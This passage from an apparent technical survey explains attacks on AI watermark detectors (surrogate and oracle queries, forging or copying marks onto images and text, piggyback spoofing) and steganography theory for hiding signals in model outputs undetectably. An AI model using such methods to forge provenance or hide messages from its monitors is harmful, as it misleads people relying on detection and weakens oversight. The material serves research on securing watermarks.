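Attackers can avoid most queries to the real detector by building a surrogate, a detector of their own that behaves roughly like it. They might train the surrogate on marked and unmarked pictures or on the real detector's outputs. They can then query it as often as they like to find changes that fool it, and try only the most promising results on the real detector. This works because changes that fool one neural network often fool another trained for the same task. *SynthID-Image* warns that releasing one model to the public can make such attacks on similar private models easier.

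WEvade, an attack described in the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), combines a surrogate with queries to the real detector and requires only the detector's yes-or-no output. Lin and Juarez (2025), in *A Crack in the Bark*, removed Tree-Ring marks from pictures using publicly available knowledge. This is a serious weakness in Tree-Ring, which had withstood regeneration well in tests by Bulychev and colleagues.

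Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, tested what attackers could do with the real detector, which is at least as useful to them as any surrogate. The attackers tried to forge marks on ordinary pictures, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps, and succeeded every time against six existing schemes, including TrustMark and Stable Signature. The average number of rounds of adjustment ranged from about 2 for RingID to 22 for WIND. Each detector had a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A stricter threshold would have made forgery somewhat harder, but it probably would not have prevented it against most of the schemes, because the attacks needed so few rounds and such small changes.

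A service that adds marks can also serve as an oracle. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (2025) examines services that edit pictures, for example by removing rain. If the service returns a picture almost unchanged except for the mark, an attacker has unmarked and marked copies to compare, the kind of matched pair that helped to defeat SDMI. The paper's proposed defense is for the service to compare the picture before and after editing, and return the original with a warning if the two are too similar.

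Amazon ran a public service that checked images for marks from its Titan image generator. The security company HiddenLayer found a way to add Titan marks to any image, which the service would detect with high confidence, and to remove them from images that Titan had made. HiddenLayer told Amazon, which fixed the fault by 13 September 2024. Amazon could fix it because it still controlled the service. A maker of music players would not have had that option.

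### Limiting what the detector reveals

Rate limits are effective against attacks that need the most queries. At 40 queries a day, Westfeld's 100,000 queries would have taken nearly seven years from one internet address. From 100 addresses they would have taken 25 days, so a service also has to recognise accounts that work together. Rijo reports that Google bars bulk queries on its SynthID detector and deletes each upload once the detector has returned a result, but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. Such signatures could help a service spot a sensitivity attack, which involves uploading thousands of nearly identical pictures, something few honest users would do. Rate limits do little against a person who has prepared a file with a surrogate and needs only a single answer. They can also hinder newsrooms and platforms that need to check many files.

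Coarse answers slow attackers down, but they give honest users less information. A p-value, for example, would show a journalist whether a result was overwhelming or borderline. A service could instead offer a few categories, such as "marked", "uncertain" and "not marked", but an attacker can still run a sensitivity attack on the boundaries between them.

Developers can also restrict access to a detector, as Anthropic does with its text detector for Claude. Attackers then have no oracle unless an approved user helps them, but most readers can't use the detector either. People outside the approved groups have to trust the developer or another organisation to report the results honestly. Ko and Kim object that this rules out independent public checks.

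A developer might instead use two marks, one with a public detector and another that only its staff can read. If attackers learn the public mark and remove only that pattern, the staff can still identify the file. But the public can't, and regeneration could remove both marks. The two marks also have to share the total distortion that people will tolerate. In the spread-spectrum example, splitting the same total energy equally between two patterns lowers each pattern's score from 12.8 to about 9.1. On a piece of 100 by 100 pixels, each score falls from 5 to 3.5.

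Giving the public a different key from the one used for embedding does not solve the problem either. Anyone with the public key can run the detector on their own computer as often as they like and use its results to remove the mark, even if the embedding key stays secret.

### A mark that comes with a proof

Ko and Kim's PP-Mark lets anyone check a picture without a secret detector. It marks the starting noise of an image generator. The generator's owner calculates a public value from a secret key, the prompt, the model's name and other settings, and this value fixes the pattern in the noise. Anyone who has the value can calculate a detection score.

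The owner also issues a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secrets used in it. This one shows that the public value comes from the secret key and that the recorded starting noise contains the right pattern. To save time, the proof checks the noise at only 32 of 1,000 positions. If 125 positions were wrong, this would catch an error 98.7 per cent of the time, but fewer errors would be easier to miss. The receipt also depends on a hash of the finished picture, so nobody can use it for a different picture.

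In the forgery test that defeated all six other schemes, PP-Mark's detector accepted 76 per cent of the forgeries when it checked only the score, and none when it also required a valid receipt. An ordinary digital signature would not always have given the same protection. Ko and Kim tested a version that combined the score with a signature, assuming that the attacker had stolen the signing key but not the secret key behind the mark. The attacker tried 10,000 public values per picture and always found one whose pattern happened to fit.

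A receipt takes about 17 seconds to produce and takes up 2.81 megabytes, often more than the picture. It is valid only for the exact pixels, so it doesn't work for a copy that has been resized or saved again as a JPEG. The score still works after many such changes, but without the receipt it can be forged. Pictures shared on social media will therefore often lose the receipt's stronger protection, just as they may lose their signed metadata. Ko and Kim accept that signing a hash of the picture is simpler, and is enough for someone who trusts the signer and only wants to know whether the picture has changed.

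The receipt does not stop anyone from removing the mark. PP-Mark's score still detected 98 per cent of marked pictures after regeneration and at least 86 per cent after attackers averaged marked samples to estimate the pattern. Those attackers did not use the public score to guide their changes. Access to the score helped forgers raise it, so it could presumably also help attackers lower it.

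## Forging a mark

Forging a watermark creates false evidence of where a file came from, whereas removing one only takes evidence away. Forgery can therefore harm people who never used the AI system. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of the Moon landing with an AI company's mark added, which the company's own detector would report as AI-generated. A forger can also make hate speech look like the work of a company's model. Jovanović and colleagues note that forgery could incriminate a particular customer if the mark's payload identifies the user.

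The possibility of forgery also weakens genuine marks, because someone who did use AI can claim that an enemy added the mark. This matters most when a mark serves as evidence against someone. A developer that uses marks to filter training data loses little if it discards a few human texts by mistake.

### False originals

In the 1990s, researchers worried mainly about false claims of ownership. Suppose Alice adds her mark to a picture, publishes the marked version and keeps the original. Bob adds his own mark to the published version and claims he made the picture. A court can settle the dispute by checking each person's supposed original for the other's mark. Bob's contains Alice's mark, because he started from her published version, but hers does not contain his.

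Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998), in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, showed that a rival can defeat this kind of test with a counterfeit original. Suppose Alice adds her mark *A* to her original *O* and publishes *O* + *A*. Bob invents a mark *B*, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents the result, *O* + *A* − *B*, as his original. The published picture equals Bob's "original" plus *B*, just as it equals Alice's original plus *A*. Alice's original differs from Bob's by *B* − *A*, so a detector that compares them finds Bob's mark in Alice's original and Alice's mark in Bob's. Both now have the same evidence, and Bob has not altered the published picture.

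*Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) treats this as a special case of the ambiguity attack, in which an attacker comes up with a mark that nobody embedded in a file but that the detector still reports. Craver et al. had proposed calculating each mark from a hash of the original picture. Bob would then need his fake original to calculate his mark, but he would also need the mark to make the fake original.

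This did not solve the problem, because detectors have false positives. Bob can invent one original and key after another, calculate the mark for each, and stop when one matches. With the spread-spectrum detector described earlier, this takes about 740 tries on average at a threshold of 3, and about 3.5 million at a threshold of 5. A computer that makes a thousand tries a second would need about an hour for the higher threshold. So a false positive rate low enough for ordinary use can be far too high when the attacker chooses what to test.

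Adelsbach and colleagues proposed accepting a mark only if it includes a digital signature from a trusted third party, so that Bob cannot produce a valid mark by himself. They proved that this works if attackers can neither break the signature scheme nor get the third party to sign for them. Somebody would have to run the signing service. The mark would also have to carry the signature, which they said could take several thousand bits, while SynthID-O has room for only 136 bits.

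Doing without a third party is difficult. According to *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking* (2006), one spread-spectrum scheme with a proof of security needed a mark more than 3.07 billion values long, which is about the number of pixels in 11,700 pictures of 512 by 512. Sencar, Li and Memon (2007), in *A new approach to countering ambiguity attacks*, suggested embedding several marks and checking a random selection of them. At a threshold of 3, Bob would need about 400 million tries to get three independent chance matches, instead of 740 to get one. But the marks would have to share the limited distortion that a picture can hide.

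Ambiguity attacks still matter for AI pictures, including those with a mark in the starting noise. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs no secret key. A hash of the author's public identity, the prompt and other settings determines the starting noise. To claim the picture, the author reveals these settings so that anyone can regenerate it and compare the result with the original. A rival would have to find settings of their own that produce a similar picture. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, the estimated chance of success per try was as low as one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. This estimate depends on an assumption about how similarity scores are distributed, because checking it directly would take more pictures than anyone could generate. The method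 only helps authors who want credit for a picture. It doesn't help readers identify AI pictures whose makers hide their origin.

### Copying a mark to another picture

A forger can also copy a genuine mark from one picture into another. In *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000), the attacker uses a filter to estimate the mark in a picture, then adapts the estimate to a second picture and adds it. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the marking method. Kutter and colleagues tried this on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective.

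A rough estimate of the pattern can be enough to forge the mark. In the spread-spectrum example, suppose the attacker gets only 65 per cent of the pattern's signs right. The correct signs then outnumber the wrong ones by 30 per cent of the pixels, so adding the estimate at strength 2 to an unmarked 256 by 256 picture gives an expected score of 2 × 0.3 × 12.8, or about 7.7, which is well above a threshold of 5.

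Copying works because a pattern that does not depend on the picture is equally valid in any picture, so designers tried to tie the mark to the picture's content. One proposal combined a robust mark with a fragile one that copying would destroy. Another embedded a signature of the most visually important parts of the picture, so that the signature would stay valid after small changes. Adelsbach and colleagues objected that signing only those parts left room for attacks. The designer has to decide how much a picture can change and still count as the same picture, and a forger can exploit any change the designer allows.

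### Forging marks on AI pictures

Müller and colleagues developed a newer version of the copy attack that targets marks in the starting noise of image generators. The attacker needs one marked picture and a different image generator, but not the original generator or its key. The attack works because separately trained generators represent pictures in similar ways, so one can roughly recover the noise pattern that another used.

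The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to attack marks from four other models. In one attack they moved marks to 100 existing pictures, and in another they generated new pictures that carried the mark. The table gives the percentage of forgeries that each detector accepted. The false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1 per cent for Tree-Ring.

| Model whose mark they forged | Gaussian Shading, existing picture | Tree-Ring, existing picture | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Tree-Ring, new picture |
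|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 96 | 84 | 100 | 99 |
| FLUX.1 | 95 | 23 | 88 | 35 |

For the new pictures, the attacker could make up to nine attempts per reference picture against Gaussian Shading and three against Tree-Ring. Gaussian Shading can also identify the user who requested a picture. Whenever its detector accepted a forgery, it attributed the forgery to the user whose picture the attacker had copied, out of a pool of 100,000 users.

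The attack altered the existing pictures considerably. Their PSNR fell to about 20 decibels, well below the 30 required in the first BOWS contest, although PSNR exaggerates the effect of small shifts. Müller and colleagues considered the quality acceptable after two-thirds of the adjustments. By that point, the detectors had accepted 86 to 100 per cent of the Gaussian Shading forgeries and 20 to 100 per cent of the Tree-Ring ones. An attacker could also leave faces and lettering untouched.

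A threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also have rejected many genuine marked pictures, because ordinary changes such as added noise lowered the genuine pictures' scores to about the same level as the forgeries' scores. Different patterns for each picture, as in Gaussian Shading, didn't stop these forgeries either, though they did stop an older attack that averaged 5,000 marked pictures and forged Tree-Ring marks in at least 90 per cent of cases. *SemBind* (2026) proposes tying the mark to what the picture shows, so that it would not fit a different scene.

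These experiments used published research schemes, not SynthID. HiddenLayer forged Amazon's Titan mark, and Aloshdenny claimed to have forged SynthID's. Both targeted marks in use, but as demonstrations rather than frauds.

### Writing text with another model's mark

Jovanović and colleagues also forged the mark, using the green-list rule they had estimated from 30,000 marked answers. They made their own model favour the tokens that seemed green. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, more than 80 per cent of the forgeries succeeded on average. A forgery succeeded if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged it as marked and GPT-4 scored its quality at 6.5 out of 10 or higher. The texts averaged about 450 tokens.

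An attacker can forge a model's mark on harmful text even if the model never writes any. One marked model, a Llama with 13 billion parameters, refused every harmful request in the tests. The researchers learned its mark from harmless answers, then used Mistral-7B, which refused only 4 per cent of such requests, to write harmful answers with that mark. Of these forgeries, 87 per cent succeeded. The researchers could also add a mark to an existing text by paraphrasing it, which worked at least 74 per cent of the time. A malicious person could use this to make a reworded version of somebody's essay look machine-written.

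Forging a mark is easier when the attacker's model divides text into the same tokens as the marked model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with the newer attack on green lists, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A small OPT model forged the mark of a larger OPT model in 92 per cent of texts on one set of prompts and 98 per cent on another. Against a Llama 3 model, which uses different tokens, the figures were 83 and 88 per cent. In their other tests, SynthID-Text was much harder to imitate.

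Forgeries may leave traces, because the attacker knows only part of the marking rule. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests for telling forged texts from genuine ones. In one set of experiments, the tests caught between 3 and 97 per cent of the forgeries, depending on the scheme and settings. Such a test might sometimes help a company defend itself, but a forgery that passes it could be even more convincing.

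### Changing the meaning and keeping the mark

The easiest way to forge a mark is to take a genuine marked answer, change a few words and attribute the result to the model. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this piggyback spoofing. It takes one query to the marked model and no knowledge of the key or the marking rule. In the paper's example, a marked biography describes Alan Turing as a British scientist born in 1912. The edited version makes him an American born in 1950, but its detection score is still 5.98.

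The researchers did this on a larger scale by having GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each text to make it wrong or reverse its meaning. Of the edited texts, 94.17 per cent stayed above the green-list threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original.

The mark survives changes to three tokens because they can lower the score only slightly. A typical 200-token passage in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests had about 159.5 green tokens and scored 8.4. Changing three separate tokens can change the colours of at most six, since each token also determines the green list for the next one. Even if all six changed from green to red, the score would only fall to 7.6.

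An attacker can also insert many more than three words. Adding 40 separate tokens to the same passage would leave an expected score of about 6.1. Pang and colleagues tested three text watermarks and could usually insert toxic words amounting to more than 20 per cent of a text's original length before the detector stopped reporting the mark. OpenAI's moderation model, which flags content that breaks the company's rules, gave the edited texts a median confidence score above 0.8 for a violation, compared with an average of about 0.01 for the originals. Because random insults make a text read oddly, these tests show only how much alteration the marks tolerate and don't measure how convincing the forgeries would be.

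Pang and colleagues call a text watermark robust if the detector is very likely to find it in every text within a certain number of edits of the original. Those texts include harmless corrections, but also versions in which the edits add a lie or an insult. A stronger guarantee against removal therefore lets a forger change more words. The detector tests whether enough of the original word choices remain, and can't identify who chose the other words.

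Using more keys makes the marking rule harder for a forger to learn, but Pang and colleagues showed that it also makes the mark easier to remove. In their Turing example, an attack that exploited the multiple keys produced a text that scored only 2.40.

Resistance to removal and resistance to forgery do not always conflict. A mark whose rule is hard to learn is harder to remove and harder to forge, but someone can still edit a genuine answer.

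### Marks that depend on meaning

One response is to design a mark that survives a faithful paraphrase but breaks when the meaning changes. Earlier designs measured meaning with general-purpose language software. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), this software often misses a large change in meaning when only a few words differ. Many schemes also based each word's mark only on the words before it. If an attacker changes the last word of "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good" to "bad", everything before it still carries a valid mark.

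In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a single green list from the meaning of the whole text. They trained a neural network to produce similar lists for a text and its paraphrase, but very different lists after somebody reversed the text's sentiment or inserted hate speech. To mark an answer, a language model writes it without a mark, then paraphrases it, favouring words from the list. The detector recalculates the list from the text it receives, so a large enough change in meaning produces the wrong list.

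The table compares this method with ordinary green lists, using two language models and two collections of 200 texts. The figures are AUC scores, which give the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. A score of 50 means the detector does no better than guessing. After a malicious edit, a low score is better, because the mark should no longer be detectable.

| Marked text | Better score | Ordinary green lists | Meaning-based lists |
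|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | High | 99–100 | 96–99 |
| Paraphrased | High | 67–78 | 67–81 |
| Sentiment reversed | Low | 94–99 | 29–38 |
| Hate speech inserted | Low | 99–100 | 19–34 |

The new method largely defeated both kinds of malicious edit without making the mark easier to remove by paraphrasing. But paraphrasing badly weakened both marks. AUC is also a poor guide to how many texts the detector would catch at the very low false positive rate a university or court would need.

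The network learned to recognise reversed sentiment and hate speech, not factual errors. Changing Turing's year of birth makes the biography wrong but hardly affects its tone, so this mark would probably survive. A network trained on factual changes might do better, but an attacker only needs to find one kind of harmful edit that it misses.

Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark should not be the only proof that a text is authentic. They suggest combining it with a digital signature, which an attacker cannot forge without the private key. A valid signature would confirm the exact words, while a watermark without a signature would show only that the model was probably involved at some stage. But changing a single word invalidates the signature. A person who wants to blame a company for altered text can claim that the signature got lost, and readers will often find that plausible.

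### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Signed metadata and a watermark on the same picture can contradict each other, though companies often attach both, expecting each to make up for the other's weaknesses. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, marked them with Pixel Seal, and then attached validly signed C2PA records that described the pictures as edited and did not mention AI. A C2PA checker would accept the record, while a Pixel Seal detector would report that AI had made the picture.

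The researchers didn't have to break any cryptography. A valid signature shows who signed the record, but not that the record is true. C2PA lets signers leave out the fact that a picture came from AI, and does not require editing software to check for an existing watermark before signing a new record.

Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking C2PA records. The site labelled the picture as AI-generated when it carried an honest record, but as edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. It did show a warning that the issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning, but they did not test one.

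The contradiction can also survive ordinary editing. The researchers compressed or cropped the marked pictures, or simulated screenshots of them, before attaching the misleading record. At least 90 per cent of the watermark's bits remained readable in every picture, above the detector's 75 per cent threshold.

Nemecek and colleagues propose flagging any picture that has both an AI watermark and a valid record that doesn't mention AI. This check correctly classified all 3,500 test files. The result shows that it is easy to build, but the test was also easy, because the researchers had made all the files, knew which watermark to look for and had chosen one that survives editing well. Editing might remove a weaker mark and leave the misleading record as the only evidence.

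When a picture's AI watermark contradicts its signed record, either could be wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call such a picture an "authenticated fake", which assumes that the watermark is genuine, but somebody could forge an AI mark on a real photograph with an honest record. A photographer might also use an AI tool for a small repair and describe the result simply as edited. A platform would help forgers discredit real photographs if it automatically trusted the watermark, and would help people disguise AI pictures if it automatically trusted the record. Somebody therefore has to check who signed the record, what they declared in it and how easily others can forge the mark.

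Signatures are more useful to people who want to prove where their work came from. A news photographer has good reason to keep the signed record attached, and a forger would need the private key to fake that photographer's signature. But someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can remove the record by taking a screenshot. A watermark is harder to remove than a signature but easier to forge. The zero-knowledge proof in Ko and Kim's PP-Mark also resists forgery, but like a signature on the exact pixels, it no longer matches once somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

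## What steganography theory proves about hidden marks

Most of the attacks described so far defeated particular marks, but steganography, the hiding of messages, has a mathematical theory that covers hidden signals in general. The theory establishes limits on how much anyone can hide from an observer and how much of a hidden signal can survive when an opponent alters the content. Some of these limits look different for AI outputs, because a developer knows far more about its own model than anyone knows about photographs.

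### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. The warden, Willie, reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a coded one. So they have to hide their messages in letters that look innocent. Willie may know their method, but he does not know the key they share.

*On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles, for example, but must not also secretly transmit their location.

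A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them. Postal censors in the twentieth century did both. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Censors also deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case either carried a code.

Anyone who tries to remove a watermark is acting as an active warden. The theory is simplest for a passive one.

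### Measuring how well a message is hidden

A passive warden has to decide whether a letter is innocent or carries a message. Let P_C(x) be the probability of a particular letter x among innocent letters, and P_S(x) its probability among letters with hidden messages. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

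The sum covers every possible letter. The result is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical, and positive if they differ.

Suppose Alice hides messages in pictures instead, and the last binary digit of each brightness value is a 1 with probability 0.6. She replaces one such digit with a digit of an encrypted message, which is a 1 with probability 0.5. The relative entropy is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 bits.

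This number limits every test that Willie could devise. A test reduces each item to one of two results, "alarm" or "no alarm", and reducing data in this way can never increase the relative entropy. Suppose Willie never raises a false alarm, and misses a hidden message with probability *β*. An innocent item then gives "no alarm" with probability 1, and an item with a message gives it with probability *β*. The relative entropy between these results is log₂(1/*β*), which cannot exceed D. Therefore

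*β* ≥ 2^(−D).

If D is 0, Willie misses every message. If it is 0.1 bits, he misses at least 93 per cent of them.

For independent items, the relative entropies add. If Alice sends 100 items that each leak 0.1 bits, the total is 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000. A warden who does not know the exact distributions may miss more.

A tiny leak can therefore matter to a company that marks everything it produces. If Google's 180 billion marked images and videos were independent and each leaked a billionth of a bit, the total would be 180 bits, and the guaranteed miss rate would be practically zero.

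### The square root law

Alice can reduce the leak by changing fewer digits. Suppose she uses the key to choose a fraction *c* of the *n* digits in a picture and replaces only those. The leak per digit is about 0.03*c*², so halving the fraction quarters the leak. The total for the picture is about 0.03*nc*². If Alice wants Willie to miss at least half of her pictures, she has to keep the total at or below 1 bit, so *c* can be at most about 5.8/√*n*.

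Alice can then hide about 580 message digits in 10,000 picture digits, and about 5,800 in a million. A picture a hundred times larger holds only ten times as much. This is the square root law, which Andrew Ker and others proved in several versions from 2007 onwards. Anderson and Petitcolas anticipated it in 1998, arguing that Willie learns more about the normal statistics as he sees more of Alice's messages, so the rate at which she can safely hide information falls, perhaps to zero.

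They also suggested that Alice could leak less by hiding each message digit in the parity of a group of picture digits, meaning whether the group contains an even or odd number of 1s. If each picture digit has a 0.6 probability of being 1, a pair is even 52 per cent of the time, and a group of three is odd 50.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are so close to 50 per cent that an encrypted message hardly changes them. If Alice keeps everything else about the groups natural, the leak per message digit falls from 0.029 bits to about 0.001 for pairs and 0.00005 for groups of three.

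But the message becomes easier to destroy, because flipping any one digit changes the parity of its group. If an active warden flips 10 per cent of the digits at random, he corrupts 10 per cent of the message when Alice uses single digits, 18 per cent when she uses pairs and 24 per cent when she uses groups of three.

The square root law applies to methods that leave some statistical trace with each change. If Alice could match the innocent distribution exactly, D would be 0 and she could hide much more. She can't do this for photographs, because nobody knows how likely each possible photograph is.

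### A warden with limited computing power

In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a different standard for security, based on what a warden can compute in a realistic amount of time. A method is secure if the warden cannot feasibly tell Alice's output from innocent output, even when he chooses the hidden message.

To meet this standard, Alice only needs a way to produce innocent items, not a formula for their distribution. She produces an item, uses the key to calculate one digit from it, and sends the item if that digit is the next one in her message. Otherwise she produces another. This takes two attempts per digit on average.

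Anderson and Petitcolas had described a manual version, in which Alice's word processor beeps whenever the digit calculated from her latest sentence is wrong. She has to rewrite about every second sentence.

The method fails when Alice has too few innocent options. If only one reply would be natural, she can't choose another without arousing suspicion. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) points out that earlier steganography schemes either assumed enough entropy or became insecure without it. Unlike Alice, who can't measure the entropy of her own letters, whoever runs a language model can read every probability as the model writes.

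### Undetectable watermarks for text

Anderson and Petitcolas imagined a machine that could compress recordings perfectly. Running an encrypted message through it in reverse would produce a plausible recording, so hiding messages would be trivial. A generative model does roughly what this machine would do in reverse, turning random numbers into plausible text or pictures. A developer can replace the random numbers with numbers that only look random.

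Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after asking it many questions of their choice. They built the first such watermark for language models. It represents each token as a string of binary digits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens.

Suppose the model gives the next digit a 70 per cent chance of being a 1. The software uses the key to calculate a number *u* between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if *u* is at most 0.7, so the chance of a 1 is still 70 per cent. The detector recalculates *u* and adds −ln(*u*) to the score for each 1 and −ln(1 − *u*) for each 0. As in Aaronson's scheme, unmarked text averages 1 per digit. Marked text averages 1.69 if the two digits were equally likely and 1.33 if one had a 90 per cent chance.

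In Aaronson's scheme, the equivalent of *u* depends only on the key and the last few tokens, so a user can find the repeated bias by comparing many answers. Christ and colleagues' scheme leaves the opening of each response unmarked until the model has made enough random choices that the opening will almost certainly never occur again. It then combines the opening with the key to produce every later *u*. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible endpoint.

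The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them.

SynthID-Text does not meet this standard even in its non-distortionary setting, because its guarantee covers only single responses. Zhao and colleagues show how weak such a guarantee can be with an extreme example, a mark that makes an image model produce only pictures of dogs. If another key would have produced only cats, any single picture could still look like a normal choice, and only a series of pictures would reveal the problem. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists the green-list scheme and Aaronson's among the marks that outsiders can detect.

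### How much entropy the mark needs

The chance variation in the detector's score grows with the square root of the text's length, so the entropy needed for detection does too. A text four times as long needs twice as much entropy in total, or half as much per word.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models typically have about one bit of entropy per word. If 1,000 words take about 1,330 tokens, they become roughly 22,600 binary digits. The mark raises the total score by about 690, which is 4.6 times the typical chance variation of about 150. That would be good evidence from a single test, but this detector runs more than 22,000 tests, one for each place where the opening might have ended. It therefore needs a higher threshold, which requires a longer text.

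Every hidden mark needs entropy. If a mark appears in responses with 10 bits of entropy, each of those responses has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so anyone can ask the same question many thousands of times and see whether the frequencies have changed. With 40 bits, this would take more than a trillion questions.

Christ and colleagues also proved that no useful watermark can be undetectable to someone with unlimited computing power. For any key, a detector with few false positives must reject nearly everything the unmarked model might write, whereas it accepts most of what the marked model writes. An attacker with unlimited time could therefore test every possible key until they found one whose detector accepts the marked outputs. With a 128-bit key, this would take about 10³⁸ tests. Marked outputs therefore contain information about the key, as in the older schemes, but nobody can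 feasibly extract it.

### Codes that look random

The watermark of Christ and colleagues needs an unbroken stretch of the original text, so small edits throughout a text can destroy it. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) set out to make an undetectable mark that could survive such edits.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can repair damage. This redundancy normally creates a pattern that anyone can see, but a pseudorandom code hides it from everyone who lacks the key. To mark an output, the developer replaces the generator's random numbers with a fresh pseudorandom codeword. The detector estimates from the output which numbers the generator used, then tests whether they are close to a codeword.

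In Christ and Gunn's design, the secret is a long list of checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword that should contain an even number of 1s. The software also flips some digits at random in every codeword, because otherwise simple algebra would reveal the pattern. A random string passes about half of the checks. If a fraction *e* of a codeword's digits are wrong, and each check covers *t* positions, it passes a fraction (1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t*)/2. With *r* checks, the expected score is

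*z* = (1 − 2*e*)^*t* × √*r*.

The table gives this score for a codeword of about 10,000 digits and about 10,000 checks. The last row shows how many different checks of each size are possible.

| Wrong digits | 3 positions per check | 6 positions per check | 10 positions per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 26 | 11 |
| 20% | 22 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Possible checks | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10³³ |

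As with Alice's parity groups, larger checks are harder to discover but easier to break. Christ and Gunn make the number of positions in each check grow only with the logarithm of the codeword's length. This lets them prove that a long enough codeword tolerates any fixed share of wrong digits below one half.

The proof that outsiders cannot see the pattern relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Many random groups of secret digits are each labelled "even" or "odd", with some labels wrong, and cryptographers believe that no fast method can tell these labels from coin tosses. Christ and Gunn need either a strong version of this assumption or the ordinary version plus a second, less established assumption. An anonymous reviewer found that the second assumption was false for the settings in Christ and Gunn's first draft, so they changed the settings.

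Deleted words cause a different problem, because they shift everything that follows. Christ and Gunn represent each digit of the codeword with a long block of text digits, which has more 1s than 0s for a 1 and more 0s than 1s for a 0. Random deletions shift the block boundaries but usually leave the majority in each block unchanged. The mark can survive any fixed rate of random deletions below 100 per cent, as long as the text is long and varied enough. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended the guarantee to a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an attacker. Their code uses a large alphabet of symbols, which requires more entropy per word than model outputs usually have.

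Alrabiah and colleagues strengthened the original code in another way, against an attacker who has seen many marked outputs and may use them to choose which digits to change. They proved that with a slightly modified code, a detector can still find the mark when nearly half of the digits are wrong. If the detector also has to read a message, the limit is a quarter. Two codewords with different messages typically differ in half of their digits, so an attacker can make a string halfway between them that could belong to either.

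Alrabiah and colleagues also built a version that remains secure when the attacker can query the detector. The detector's answers reveal only whether a string is still close enough to a genuine codeword, not the secret checks, so the sensitivity attack on older marks would not work on the code itself. An attacker could still use the answers to learn which changes to a picture cause the most errors in the recovered codeword.

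*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) reports that every later watermark that was both undetectable and robust to significant changes used a pseudorandom code. Alrabiah and colleagues explain why a language model's mark must contain one. Someone could ask the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". If the sequence looks random but the detector still recognises it after some changes, the sequence is a codeword of a pseudorandom code.

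### Text and pictures in practice

These codes are poorly suited to text. If a model gives the next digit a 30 per cent chance of being a 1, Christ and Gunn's method writes a 1 with probability 60 per cent when the codeword has a 1, and always writes a 0 when the codeword has a 0. This keeps the overall chance of a 1 at 30 per cent, but the text differs from the codeword 20 per cent of the time. When the model is nearly certain of a digit, the text differs almost half the time. If one bit of entropy per word were spread evenly over 17 digits per token, about 49.5 per cent of the digits would be wrong before anyone edited the text.

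*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a DeepSeek language model. At reasonable text quality, the model's output had too little entropy for the original detector to find the mark.

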